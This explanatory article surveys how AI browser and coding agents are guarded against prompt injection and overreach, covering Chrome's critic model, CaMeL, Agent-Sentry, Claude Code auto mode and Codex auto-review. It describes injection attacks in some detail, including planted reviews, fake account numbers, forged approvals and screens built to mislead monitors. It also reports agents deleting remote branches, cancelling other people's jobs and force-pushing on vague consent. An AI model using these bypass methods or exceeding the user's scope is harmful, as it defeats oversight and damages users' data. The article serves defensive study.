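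Chrome's agent, which Google calls auto browse, fills in forms, logs into websites and shops for the user. Google began offering a preview to paying subscribers on 28 January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The agent's planner is a Gemini model that reads web pages, so text on a page can mislead it. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a separate Gemini model, the *User Alignment Critic*, that approves or vetoes each action before the browser carries it out. It receives only metadata about the action, never the raw page. (Claude Code's second model also works from a reduced record.)

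Parker illustrates the design with an agent shopping for T-shirts. Suppose the user asks for a plain blue one in medium, and somebody has planted an instruction in a customer review to buy a $200 gift card:

1. The planner reads the shop's page, including the review, and proposes adding the gift card to the cart.
2. The critic receives a description of that action and judges whether it serves the user's goal.
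3. A gift card has nothing to do with a T-shirt, so the critic vetoes the action and gives the planner feedback.
4. The planner makes a new plan and proposes adding a blue T-shirt. The critic approves, and the browser clicks the button.
5. If the planner had kept proposing actions that the critic rejected, it could have returned control to the user.
6. At the payment page, the agent stops and asks the user to complete the purchase.

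Parker argues that web content cannot poison the critic "directly", but it may still do so indirectly, depending on where the description comes from. If the planner writes it, the review might mislead the planner into describing the gift card as a T-shirt. If the browser builds it from the button itself, the shop still chooses the button's label. Parker doesn't explain which fields the metadata contains or how Chrome fills them in.

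The planner and the critic are both Gemini models, which matters more for misreadings than for attacks. The planted review reaches only the planner, so a weakness that both models share doesn't help the attacker much. But if Gemini tends to read "medium" as a men's size, the critic may make the same mistake as the planner and approve the wrong shirt.

Google has not published how often the critic lets harmful actions through or vetoes harmless ones. Parker says that attack success rates from automated tests guide Chrome's engineers, but does not give the rates. In August, Berschadski (2026) wrote in *Future Mode Part 2* that the critic vetoes a hijacked action "instantly", but also gave no figures.

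### Limits around the critic

Chrome also limits which websites the agent can use, so that an agent shopping for a shirt can't open the user's webmail in another tab. Parker describes two sets of sites for each session. The agent may read sites in the read-only set, and may read, click and type on sites in the read-writable set. An agent could, for example, collect ingredients from a recipe site and fill a cart at a grocer. Chrome withholds content from other sites, including advertisements embedded in a permitted page.

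The browser enforces these sets, but a model helps choose them. When the planner wants to open a new site, a variant of the critic decides whether the site is relevant to the task, again without reading untrusted content. When the planner writes a web address itself, a fixed rule also limits it to known, public addresses, since an invented address could carry private data to an attacker.

The first version tracked only the read-writable set. In January and February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browsers with agents for *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026). They found that Chrome with Gemini met the preconditions for one site to steal data from another if an injection succeeded, but they demonstrated a complete attack only on ChatGPT Atlas.

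Site limits also can't separate the parts of one page. The shop that sells the T-shirt also hosts the malicious review and may display the user's saved card. In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose that website operators label each part. Their software hides untrusted and confidential parts from the agent behind placeholders, and asks the user before any action that breaks its rules. They tested it on 28 linked websites, assuming that an attacker controls the model's output whenever the model reads untrusted text. No attack succeeded, whereas 53% to 73% succeeded against SOPGuard, a defence that restricts data flows between sites. Depending on the model, the agent completed 67% to 86% of harmless tasks. The protection follows from the design, but it depends on operators labelling their pages correctly, and few have any reason to do so yet.

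Chrome's remaining safeguard is the user's confirmation. The user must confirm before the agent opens any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical portals. The agent also asks before signing in with a saved password, which the model can't read. Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" before purchases, payments and messages, which is a weaker promise than the one for listed sites. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* tells users that they may have to finalise financial transactions, accept terms of service and create accounts themselves. It adds that the safeguards don't guarantee protection, and that the user is responsible for the agent's mistakes, including unexpected purchases.

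### A reader without tools

Parker names two designs that partly inspired the critic. Both keep the planner away from untrusted content, whereas Chrome's planner reads it and only the critic is kept away from it.

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into a *privileged* model, which takes the user's requests and can use tools, and a *quarantined* model, which reads untrusted text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch the email, which the controller stores as $VAR1. The privileged model then sends a command to summarize $VAR1. The quarantined model writes the summary, which the controller stores as $VAR2 and displays to the user. The privileged model handles only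 these two names, not the text stored under them. An instruction hidden in the email can corrupt the summary, but the quarantined model cannot send or delete anything.

However, the privileged model can't base its next step on what the email says. If the user writes "Do what Alice asked in her email", the model sees only that request and the variable name $VAR1. Willison makes one exception by letting the quarantined model choose from a fixed list, such as "urgent" or "not urgent", because the controller can verify that the answer is on the list. He called his own proposal "pretty bad" because it complicates the software and makes the assistant less pleasant to use.

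This separation also leaves a gap. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, and an instruction planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document there without having read either address.

### A plan written before reading

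CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, addresses this gap. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who wants the assistant to look up Bob's address in the latest email and remind him of a meeting the next day:

1. The privileged model turns the request into a short program before reading any outside data. The program fetches the last email, has the quarantined model extract Bob's address, and sends the reminder to that address.
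2. CaMeL's own interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from. The address came from an email, so the interpreter marks it as untrusted.
3. Before sending, the interpreter applies a fixed policy. If the address is on the user's trusted list, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, the system can ask the user.

Each value carries tags that record its sources and who may read it. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes, the policy receives the tool call, its arguments and their tags, and either allows or denies the call.

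In CaMeL, an attacker who controls the email can't add a step to the program, but the policy doesn't check whether the extracted address belongs to the intended recipient. If the office assistant extracts Sam Reyes's address instead of Sam Okafor's, and both are trusted contacts, CaMeL allows the message to go to the wrong person.

Fixing the plan in advance also rules out tasks in which the data determines the steps. A program can contain branches, such as "if the page is in English, email Alice", but the planner has to anticipate each one. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed none of the open-ended tasks in the benchmark *AgentDyn* (2026). CaMeL also used many tokens in AttriGuard's tests. Somebody has to write and maintain the policies. Willison expects people to approve everything without reading when a policy sends them too many decisions, and Chrome's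 confirmations carry the same risk.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested how well planning ahead works for an agent that operates ordinary desktop programs, where a cookie banner or an open window can change what to click. The agent's plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. Roughly half of each plan was fallbacks that never ran. With the strongest models, the agent kept up to 57% of the performance of an agent that looks at the screen before each step.

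An attacker can exploit those branches with a misleading image or button that makes the quarantined model misreport what is on the screen, so that the program takes the branch the attacker wants. Foerster and colleagues tried having an independent model verify the report. They also built an attack that gets the quarantined model to return a plausible answer that the verifier is likely to accept. Both models examine the same screen, so the attacker can design it to mislead both.

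### A forged approval in a shared record

Many agent systems don't isolate their checker at all. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, September 2026) examines a pipeline with four components. The supervisor, which is ordinary software, passes each task along. The researcher retrieves documents, the validator judges whether the task is safe, and the executor carries it out on a database of 1,000 email records. The researcher and validator run on the same Gemma 4 model, and all four components communicate through one shared record.

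The researchers used 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, and ran each three times under two attacks. To simulate poisoned memory, they replaced the validator with a routine that forged an approval without calling the model. In the other attack, the researcher component retrieved a document with a claim that somebody had already approved the task, and the real validator judged the resulting summary.

The executor also has an authorisation layer. It requires a signed token, valid only once and for one task, and then checks whether a policy permits the action. The policy check does not depend on the validator's decision.

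| Attack | Protection | Unsafe tasks executed | Unsafe tasks the validator stage approved | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned memory | None | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Poisoned memory | Authorisation | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forged claim in a document | None | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Forged claim in a document | Authorisation | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |
| Forged claim in a document | Authorisation and observer | 0% | 4.2% | 7.4% |

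The setup determined the results for poisoned memory. The forging routine approved everything, so every unsafe task went through without authorisation. In the main runs, the authorisation policy contained the same safe and unsafe labels that the researchers used for scoring, so no unsafe task could go through with authorisation. A separate hand-written list of permitted actions also stopped every unsafe task, but the same group wrote both the list and the tasks, and the list agreed with all 60 labels. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how easily poisoned memory fools a validator or how good a realistic policy would be.

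It does show how a shared record can lead to a common-cause failure. Once the record contains a forged approval, every component that relies on it acts as though a review had taken place, so a second executor reading the same record would make the same mistake. The policy check stops the action because it works out permission again from the action itself.

The signed token loses this independence if the attacker obtains the signing key. In separate runs, the researchers gave the attacker the key and tested each half of the authorisation layer alone. With only the token, the result was the same as with no protection, because the attacker could sign the forged approval and the signature doesn't establish that the action is permitted. No unsafe task ran with only the policy.

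The forged document never got the real validator to approve an unsafe task, but it did make it block about half of the safe ones. The fall from 59.3% to 49.1% is chance, since authorisation can't reverse a rejection. Blocking safe tasks could be enough for an attacker who only wants to stop people working. Chrome's critic avoids this problem because it would never receive the forged claim.

Safin and colleagues reduced these false alarms with an *observer*, another call to the same model that deletes claims of prior approval before the validator reads the summary. The validator then blocked 8 of 108 safe tasks instead of 53. It also approved 3 of 72 unsafe tasks, but the policy stopped them. The researchers think the blatant claim had made the validator reject tasks indiscriminately, and that without it the validator judged each task on its merits and sometimes erred.

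They acknowledge that a subtler claim might both get past the observer and persuade the validator. They used only one model, one architecture and 13 types of action, and tested the two halves only once. The false alarm rate was unstable, with a 95% interval from 28% to 70% before they added the observer.

Separating judgement from authorisation limits the damage when a validator fails, but the policy covers only what its authors wrote into it. The hand-written list compares the type of action with the data it touches. For the office assistant, a similar rule allowing emails to clients would allow an email to Sam Reyes even if the user meant a different Sam.

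### Paying the bill in a file

Some requests are impossible to check without outside text. Sequeira and Iqbal give the example "pay the bill from bills.txt". The agent opens the file and proposes a payment to an account number that isn't in the request. Chrome's critic would have the user's request to pay a bill, but not the contents of the file. Agent-Sentry gives its checker a small piece of the file after two other checks prove inconclusive.

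The agent first reports where each argument of a tool call came from, such as the user's request, an address book or an email. A classifier uses these sources and the order of the calls to allow the action, block it or mark it ambiguous. For ambiguous actions, a fixed rule checks whether sensitive values, such as recipients and account numbers, have appeared in earlier legitimate runs and come from a trusted source. A new account number from a file fails this check, so a language model judge decides.

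The judge receives the request, the proposed call, the source of each argument, a few earlier calls and a short excerpt of the relevant text. Markers label the excerpt as data, and the judge is instructed to treat any command inside it as a sign of attack. If the account number appears in the ordinary part of the bill, the judge should allow the payment. If it comes from an added line such as "use this account instead", the judge should block it.

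Sequeira and Iqbal tested Agent-Sentry by replaying recorded runs. Their own benchmark contains 5,380 runs, and they also recorded 670 on the original AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks. They built two versions of the classifier, one that learns from examples and one that combines hand-written tests.

| Method and test | Harmless runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Learned classifier, own benchmark | 96.4% | 96.8% |
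| Learned classifier, original tasks | 69.1% | 91.2% |
| Hand-written tests, original tasks | 87.1% | 93.2% |
| Hand-written tests, fitted and scored on the same original tasks | 95.1% | 94.3% |
| CaMeL, original tasks | 31.0% | 99.3% |

The paper's abstract gives the 95.1% and 94.3%, which come from fitting and scoring the system on the same runs. The 87.1% and 93.2% better indicate how the system would handle new requests, because they come from runs that weren't used to fit it. At 93.2%, Agent-Sentry misses about one attack in 15. CaMeL misses about one in 140, but it lets the user finish less than a third of harmless tasks. The comparison is rough, since CaMeL carried out the tasks while Agent-Sentry only judged recordings. CaMeL also took about 27 seconds per run, against 4 to 5 for Agent-Sentry.

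On the researchers' own benchmark, the learned version sent only 3.1% of actions to the judge. The judge alone did about as well as the whole system, allowing 98.0% of harmless runs and blocking 95.4% of attacks. With a plainer prompt, the same judge allowed 82.0% of harmless runs and blocked 75.5% of attacks. An operator who relied on the judge alone would therefore depend heavily on the wording of its prompt.

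All three checks also rely on the agent's own model to report where each value came from, and an injection that manipulates the model may distort that report too. Agent-Sentry reduces this dependence by comparing reported sources with the actual text where it can, but Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that some dependence remains. They tested three fixed wordings of the attacks, and Agent-Sentry blocked 91% to 92% of the attacks with each wording, but they didn't test attackers who revise their text after a failed attempt.

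### Correct details and planted ones

An attacker could replace the whole bill with a convincing fake that contains the attacker's account number. Agent-Sentry's judge would then have no added command to detect, and Sequeira and Iqbal say the judge won't reliably block such a payment. Chrome's critic has even less information, because it can't compare the number with any part of the bill.

If a checker has no evidence that separates a correct account number from a planted one, it must block both at the same rate, *b*. Its false positive rate on these payments is then *b* and its false negative rate is 1 − *b*, so

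false positive rate + false negative rate = 1.

A checker that lets every genuine bill through also lets every fake through, and one that blocks 30% of genuine bills stops only 30% of fakes. Neither a more capable model nor a panel of such models would do better in the same position.

| Checker | What it can use | A planted command | A planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome's critic | The user's goal and a description of the action | Doesn't reach it directly | Passes if the action fits the goal |
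| CaMeL's policy | The tool call and the source of each value | Can't add steps to the plan | Passes if the policy trusts the value |
| Safin and colleagues' policy | The action and the data it touches | Doesn't reach it | Passes if the action is permitted |
| Agent-Sentry's judge | The request, the call, sources and excerpts | Reaches it, marked as data | Passes if it looks like normal content |

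False claims cause the same problem as false numbers. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) considers an agent that chooses which product to install after reading a false statement about a competitor. The statement contains no instruction, and installing the chosen product serves the user's goal, so checking whether the action fits the request would not reveal a problem. In the T-shirt example, a seller could post a review falsely claiming that a rival's blue shirts shrink, and the critic would approve whichever blue shirt the planner chose.

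To solve this, the checker needs information from somewhere the attacker can't reach. More text from the same page isn't enough, because the attacker may have written that too. Agent-Sentry's list of values from earlier runs can provide this information if the user has paid the same company before. Users can also put the detail in the request themselves, as in "pay the bill, to the account ending 4471", so that the assistant needs only the amount from the file. Without either, the assistant can show the account number before paying, and the user can compare it with last month's bank statement.

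## Claude Code's second model for approving actions

A user can compare one account number with a bank statement, but few people would check that carefully throughout an afternoon of programming. Claude Code originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93% of these requests, and over time people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Some users switched the requests off.

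In March 2026 Anthropic introduced *auto mode*, in which a second model, the classifier, approves or blocks actions in the user's place. It became the default for new sessions on several plans on 14 August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It is now the default for terminal sessions on every plan. In one published test, the classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while in another, auto mode let through 81% of unauthorised actions. The tests differ mainly in whether the danger is visible in the command itself or depends on a limit that the user never stated.

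### What the classifier reviews

Claude Code handles each proposed action in a fixed order, which Anthropic's *Permission modes* sets out:

1. The user's own rules come first. A rule can allow a particular command, forbid it, or require a request for approval. Auto mode suspends rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code it likes.
2. Claude Code allows actions that only read or search files, and most edits inside the project folder. Anthropic's reason for exempting those edits is that users can review them through version control, software that records every change.
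3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier usually runs on Claude Sonnet 5, regardless of which Claude model the agent uses. It receives the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls, and a file of standing instructions for the project. Claude Code leaves out the agent's explanations because they could lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example if the agent claimed that the user had implicitly approved an action. It also leaves out tool results because attackers can plant instructions there. Chrome's critic never receives the raw page for the same reason.

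Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs. When the classifier also received explanations and tool results, it did worse on a set of actions in which the agent had overstepped. When it received only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

Two cases adapted from Anthropic's incident log show what the classifier should stop. In the first, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, and they can exist on the user's computer, a shared server or both. The agent tried to delete branches on the server whose names matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the local ones. In the second, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a computation running on a shared cluster. The agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, though that job could have belonged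 to someone else.

The classifier is instructed to treat any choice the agent makes for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. It therefore only has to recognise that the request leaves the choice open, without working out which branches or which job the user meant. With such a rule, the office assistant would be stopped from emailing either Sam until the user had said which one.

The classifier doesn't see tool results, so if the user never mentioned job abc123, it can't determine whether the agent found that ID in a list of jobs or made it up. Anthropic has since given it a few facts that don't depend on what the agent reports. Claude Code itself checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it, and checks whether code is about to go to a public or a private destination. Anthropic added much of this context after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company,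 found synthetic attacks that got past the classifier. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks then fell from 12% to 7%.

### After a block

When auto mode blocks an action, the run continues, and the agent receives a refusal in place of the tool's result, with an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user to decide. At launch, Claude Code ended unattended runs at this point because there was nobody to ask, but Anthropic now lets the agent keep working without the blocked action.

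Users can overrule many blocks by telling the agent that the specific action is allowed. For example, to approve a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a branch, the user has to name the branch. Saying "You can force-push" isn't enough. One approval normally covers one action.

The classifier also enforces limits that users state in conversation, such as "don't push". It rereads the conversation for these limits at each check, so a limit can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long history. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any limit that must hold.

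### When the agent gives the orders

Claude Code can hand part of a task to a *subagent*, a second agent with its own conversation, where the main agent's instruction replaces the user's message. Suppose a user asks Claude Code to delete old branches, and the main agent tells a subagent, "Delete every branch on the server older than 90 days." A classifier that reviewed only the subagent's work would compare the deletions with that instruction and find an exact match, even though the main agent had misread the user. CaptainAgent's teams similarly worked from a garbled version of the user's task.

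The classifier therefore reviews the order before the subagent starts, while the order can still be identified as the main agent's choice and not the user's. It then reviews each of the subagent's actions, as it would the main agent's. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its work and final report, because something the subagent read may have hijacked it partway through.

The first two checks can block, but the last can only add a warning to the report. The main agent may still rely on the report despite the warning. Agents in the failed runs described earlier seldom acted on evidence that something was wrong. However, any action the main agent then proposes goes through the usual checks.

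### Blocking only when both stages object

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model outputs a single yes or no without reasoning, and its prompt instructs it to err towards blocking. If this stage flags the action, the same model receives the same input again and reasons before deciding. Claude Code blocks the action only if both stages flag it.

Anthropic tested the stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders.

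| | Harmless calls blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage blocks about 5% (0.4 / 8.5) of the harmless calls that reach it. It blocks about 89% (83 / 93.4) of the overeager actions that reach it and wrongly clears the other 11%. It can't catch anything that the first stage allowed, so improving the second stage alone couldn't bring the miss rate below 6.6%.

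Requiring two objections reverses the rule in the example of the two Sams, where a single dissent among the three interpreters was enough to raise an alarm. It reduces false alarms but increases misses. The two stages also use the same model and input, so a request that misleads the first can easily mislead the second.

The 17% figure is nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes overstepping that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

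Even with a false positive rate of 0.4%, most blocks may be mistakes, because dangerous calls are rare. Anthropic doesn't say how rare. Suppose one call in 1,000 is dangerous. The probability that a blocked call is dangerous is then

(0.001 × 0.83) / (0.001 × 0.83 + 0.999 × 0.004) ≈ 17%.

If 10 of 10,000 calls were dangerous, the classifier would correctly block about 8 of them and wrongly block about 40 harmless calls. The first stage alone would correctly block about 9 and wrongly block about 850. More than about one call in 200 would have to be dangerous for most of the two-stage blocks to be correct. An operator therefore can't conclude that the classifier is working badly just because most of the blocked actions were harmless. Each false block usually means one retry, since the agent can look for another way to do the same thing.

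### Vague words taken as consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified a dangerous action, such as a deletion or a force-push, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had said "Clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, a set of proposed changes to a project. The classifier treated this as permission to force-push, which the user hadn't mentioned. In other cases it treated approval of an earlier, similar action as approval of the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

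The agent makes the same kind of mistake when it interprets "clean up" to include overwriting shared history. Its explanations are removed, so they can't influence the classifier to accept that reading. But both models still read the user's vague request, and both come from the same developer, so the classifier is a much less independent check on this kind of error than on an instruction hidden in a file the classifier never receives.

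### What 1,053 people approved

Before changing the default, Anthropic compared the classifier with people. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew it was an evaluation, but not which behaviour the company was measuring. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

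The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other counts follow by subtraction:

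| | Classifier blocked | Classifier missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If testers and classifier had missed commands independently, the testers would have refused the usual 13.6% of the 116 commands that the classifier missed:

116 × 143 / 1,053 ≈ 16.

They refused only 6, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked. They and the classifier therefore tended to miss the same commands, perhaps because some looked more ordinary than others. If every session counts as a separate test, chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. The evidence is weaker if the company reused a small number of commands.

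The correlation between these misses is about 0.09 on the scale that Kohli used for pairs of judges. It couldn't have exceeded 0.14 here, because the testers missed many commands that the classifier caught, so 0.09 is not as small as it looks next to the 0.39 between judges.

If either a person or the classifier could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. An operator who also asked people to approve every action would stop six more commands but bring back all the interruptions.

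The testers had less reason to be careful than most developers, because none of their own code was at risk. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands either side would have stopped in the study, so 89% and 13.6% describe only how each handled harmful ones. But users seem inattentive in ordinary use too. By August, they were approving 97% of requests to run individual actions, yet they rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans. They seem to read more carefully when asked about the whole task.

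Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the study, but a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### Codex's reviewer and a commissioned attack test

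OpenAI's Codex has had a similar check since April, described in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). Codex works inside a *sandbox*, a set of fixed limits on which files and networks it can reach. Actions inside these limits need no approval. When an action would go beyond them, a separate Codex agent decides whether to approve it.

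In an illustration of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of those denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

Codex's reviewer receives more information than Claude Code's classifier. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it usually also gets tool results and the agent's visible messages, and it can look up missing facts. That helps it identify what a command would affect, but it also means planted text can reach the reviewer. In OpenAI's own tests with synthetic cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of injected ones in three categories of attack. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers misled it into approving some commands, and that they don't expect such a system to offer firm guarantees.

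Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products against indirect prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, for a total of 720 attempts per model. The attacker's aims included stealing data, committing financial fraud and phishing for passwords.

| Model | With automatic review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% each | 0.09% on average |
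| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack even without auto mode. On average, 0.09% of attacks succeeded, or about two in 2,160 attempts. That left the safeguards almost nothing to stop, so the test can't show how well they work. The test is more informative about OpenAI's reviewer, because turning on Auto-review cut successful attacks on Codex by about two thirds.

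Anthropic states several limits of the results. Trajectory Labs connected both products to a browser through its own software, which left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension. Anthropic therefore advises reading the results as a measure of the underlying models. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its highest reasoning setting, while the Claude models ran at "high". OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

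An operator also learns less from ten repeats of one scenario than from ten different scenarios. If the repeats usually have the same outcome, no successes in 72 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%.

The attacks had been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody revised them to get past auto mode. MELON, too, did far better against fixed attacks than against adaptive ones. Later in August, security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a multi-step attack through outside content could still succeed against auto mode. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, later agreed that it wasn't a classic prompt injection.

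### Limits that the user never stated

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave auto mode a much harder test in April. They wrote 128 routine technical requests to delete branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Some requests name one target, while others refer to a group, such as "the stale jobs" in a range of ticket numbers. Each request has a reference answer listing the targets the agent may change. The simulated systems also contain similar targets it must leave alone, such as another person's job for the same ticket.

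The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something.

| | Unauthorised actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |

The remaining 93 actions, 36.8% of the total, never reached the classifier, because auto mode allows some kinds of action without review. Of these, 51 were unauthorised, and a better classifier would not have caught them.

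Auto mode only slightly increased the share of tasks the agent completed safely, from 29.7% with no permission checks to 32.8%. In simulated production systems, where mistakes matter more, the classifier blocked more actions but was not much more accurate. It allowed 74.7% of unauthorised actions there, compared with 88.1% in low-risk settings, but it also blocked 34.8% of authorised ones, up from 9.2%.

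Ji and colleagues don't think their 81.0% contradicts Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic's sample came from ordinary work where the agent had occasionally gone too far, whereas theirs puts permitted and forbidden targets side by side and often leaves the request vague about which is which. Their rates don't estimate what a typical user would experience. A language model judged the individual actions, and it agreed with a human on 44 of the 50 actions they checked.

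In this test, the classifier blocked 30% of the unauthorised actions it reviewed and 32% of the authorised ones, so a block did not indicate whether the user had permitted the action. A checker's blocks are equally uninformative when it has no evidence to distinguish a genuine account number from a planted one.

A follow-up on the same 128 requests suggests that the classifier did lack evidence. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested recent versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of unauthorised actions, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. But 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results. In one example, a user asks the agent to delete stale files for a range of tickets. The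 reference answer permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention whose files they are.

The miss rates are therefore high partly because some requests don't specify which targets the user authorised. The misses are still errors, because the classifier's instructions treat the agent's own choices as unauthorised, and it approved many targets that the agent had picked. If it had followed those instructions strictly, it would also have blocked many authorised actions, because the same requests didn't specify those targets either.

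Yang and colleagues then added a sentence with the missing limits to each request, for example that the agent may delete only files in the development environment that belong to the user Alex and to the login component. They asked each checker about the same recorded actions again:

| Checker | Unauthorised allowed, original request | Unauthorised allowed, limits stated | Authorised blocked, original request | Authorised blocked, limits stated |
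|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The 67% for Claude Code differs from the earlier 54% because the classifier sometimes changed its decisions when it was given the same actions again. It approved 13 of the 24 unauthorised actions in the first round, 10 in the second and 16 in the third.

Both kinds of error fell together, which neither a stricter threshold nor a stronger model achieved. With a more capable OpenAI model as its reviewer, Codex approved 82 of 84 unauthorised actions, up from 77. Claude Opus 5.5 seemed to reduce Claude Code's misses from 10 to 1, but only because it refused to answer at the second stage, which Claude Code counts as a block.

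Adding tool results didn't help by itself either. In a common test of nine models, adding them to the original requests changed the miss rate from 58% to 62%. With the limits stated, adding the same results lowered it from 9% to 2%. A command to cancel a job may contain only its number, so the checker needs the list of jobs to determine who owns it and the user's rule to determine whether the owner matters. Claude Code's classifier doesn't receive the list of jobs.

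When the limits were explicit, Codex's reviewer approved some actions even though it recognised that the user hadn't consented to them. In one run, it rated 76 of the 84 unauthorised actions as poorly authorised, but it still approved 16 of the 30 that it considered medium risk, usually because it expected the damage to be small or reversible. This differs from Anthropic's misses, in which the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged the consent.

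Stating the limits helped the agents even more than it helped the checkers. When the three agents repeated the tasks with the extra sentence, none proposed an unauthorised action in 384 runs. But the researchers took those sentences from the reference answers, so they were complete and correct, whereas real users would have to think of the limits themselves. A clarifying question could prompt them to, but auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask.

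### Sandboxes and high-stakes work

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, Willison (2026) objected in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that an AI-based defence can give different answers to the same input. He prefers a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules. After the August results came out, Willison (2026) accepted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that the classifier is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he noted that it had still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the injection results.

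A sandbox is valuable as a second check because it fails for different reasons than a model does. It doesn't interpret text, so no wording in a file or web page can make it allow a connection that its rules forbid. It also doesn't assess what the user wanted, so if its rules let the agent delete branches, the agent can delete the wrong ones.

Anthropic notes that sandboxes also take work to maintain, since each new capability needs configuring, and that any task requiring network access weakens the isolation. Codex combines the two approaches by sending its reviewer only the actions that would leave the sandbox, and Claude Code users can run a sandbox and auto mode together. In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments.

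For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves. That will help only if they read more carefully than the testers, who missed more than four in five dangerous commands even early in a session. Claude Code users can save their attention for such cases by leaving routine commands to the classifier and writing a fixed rule that requires their approval for, say, every production deployment.
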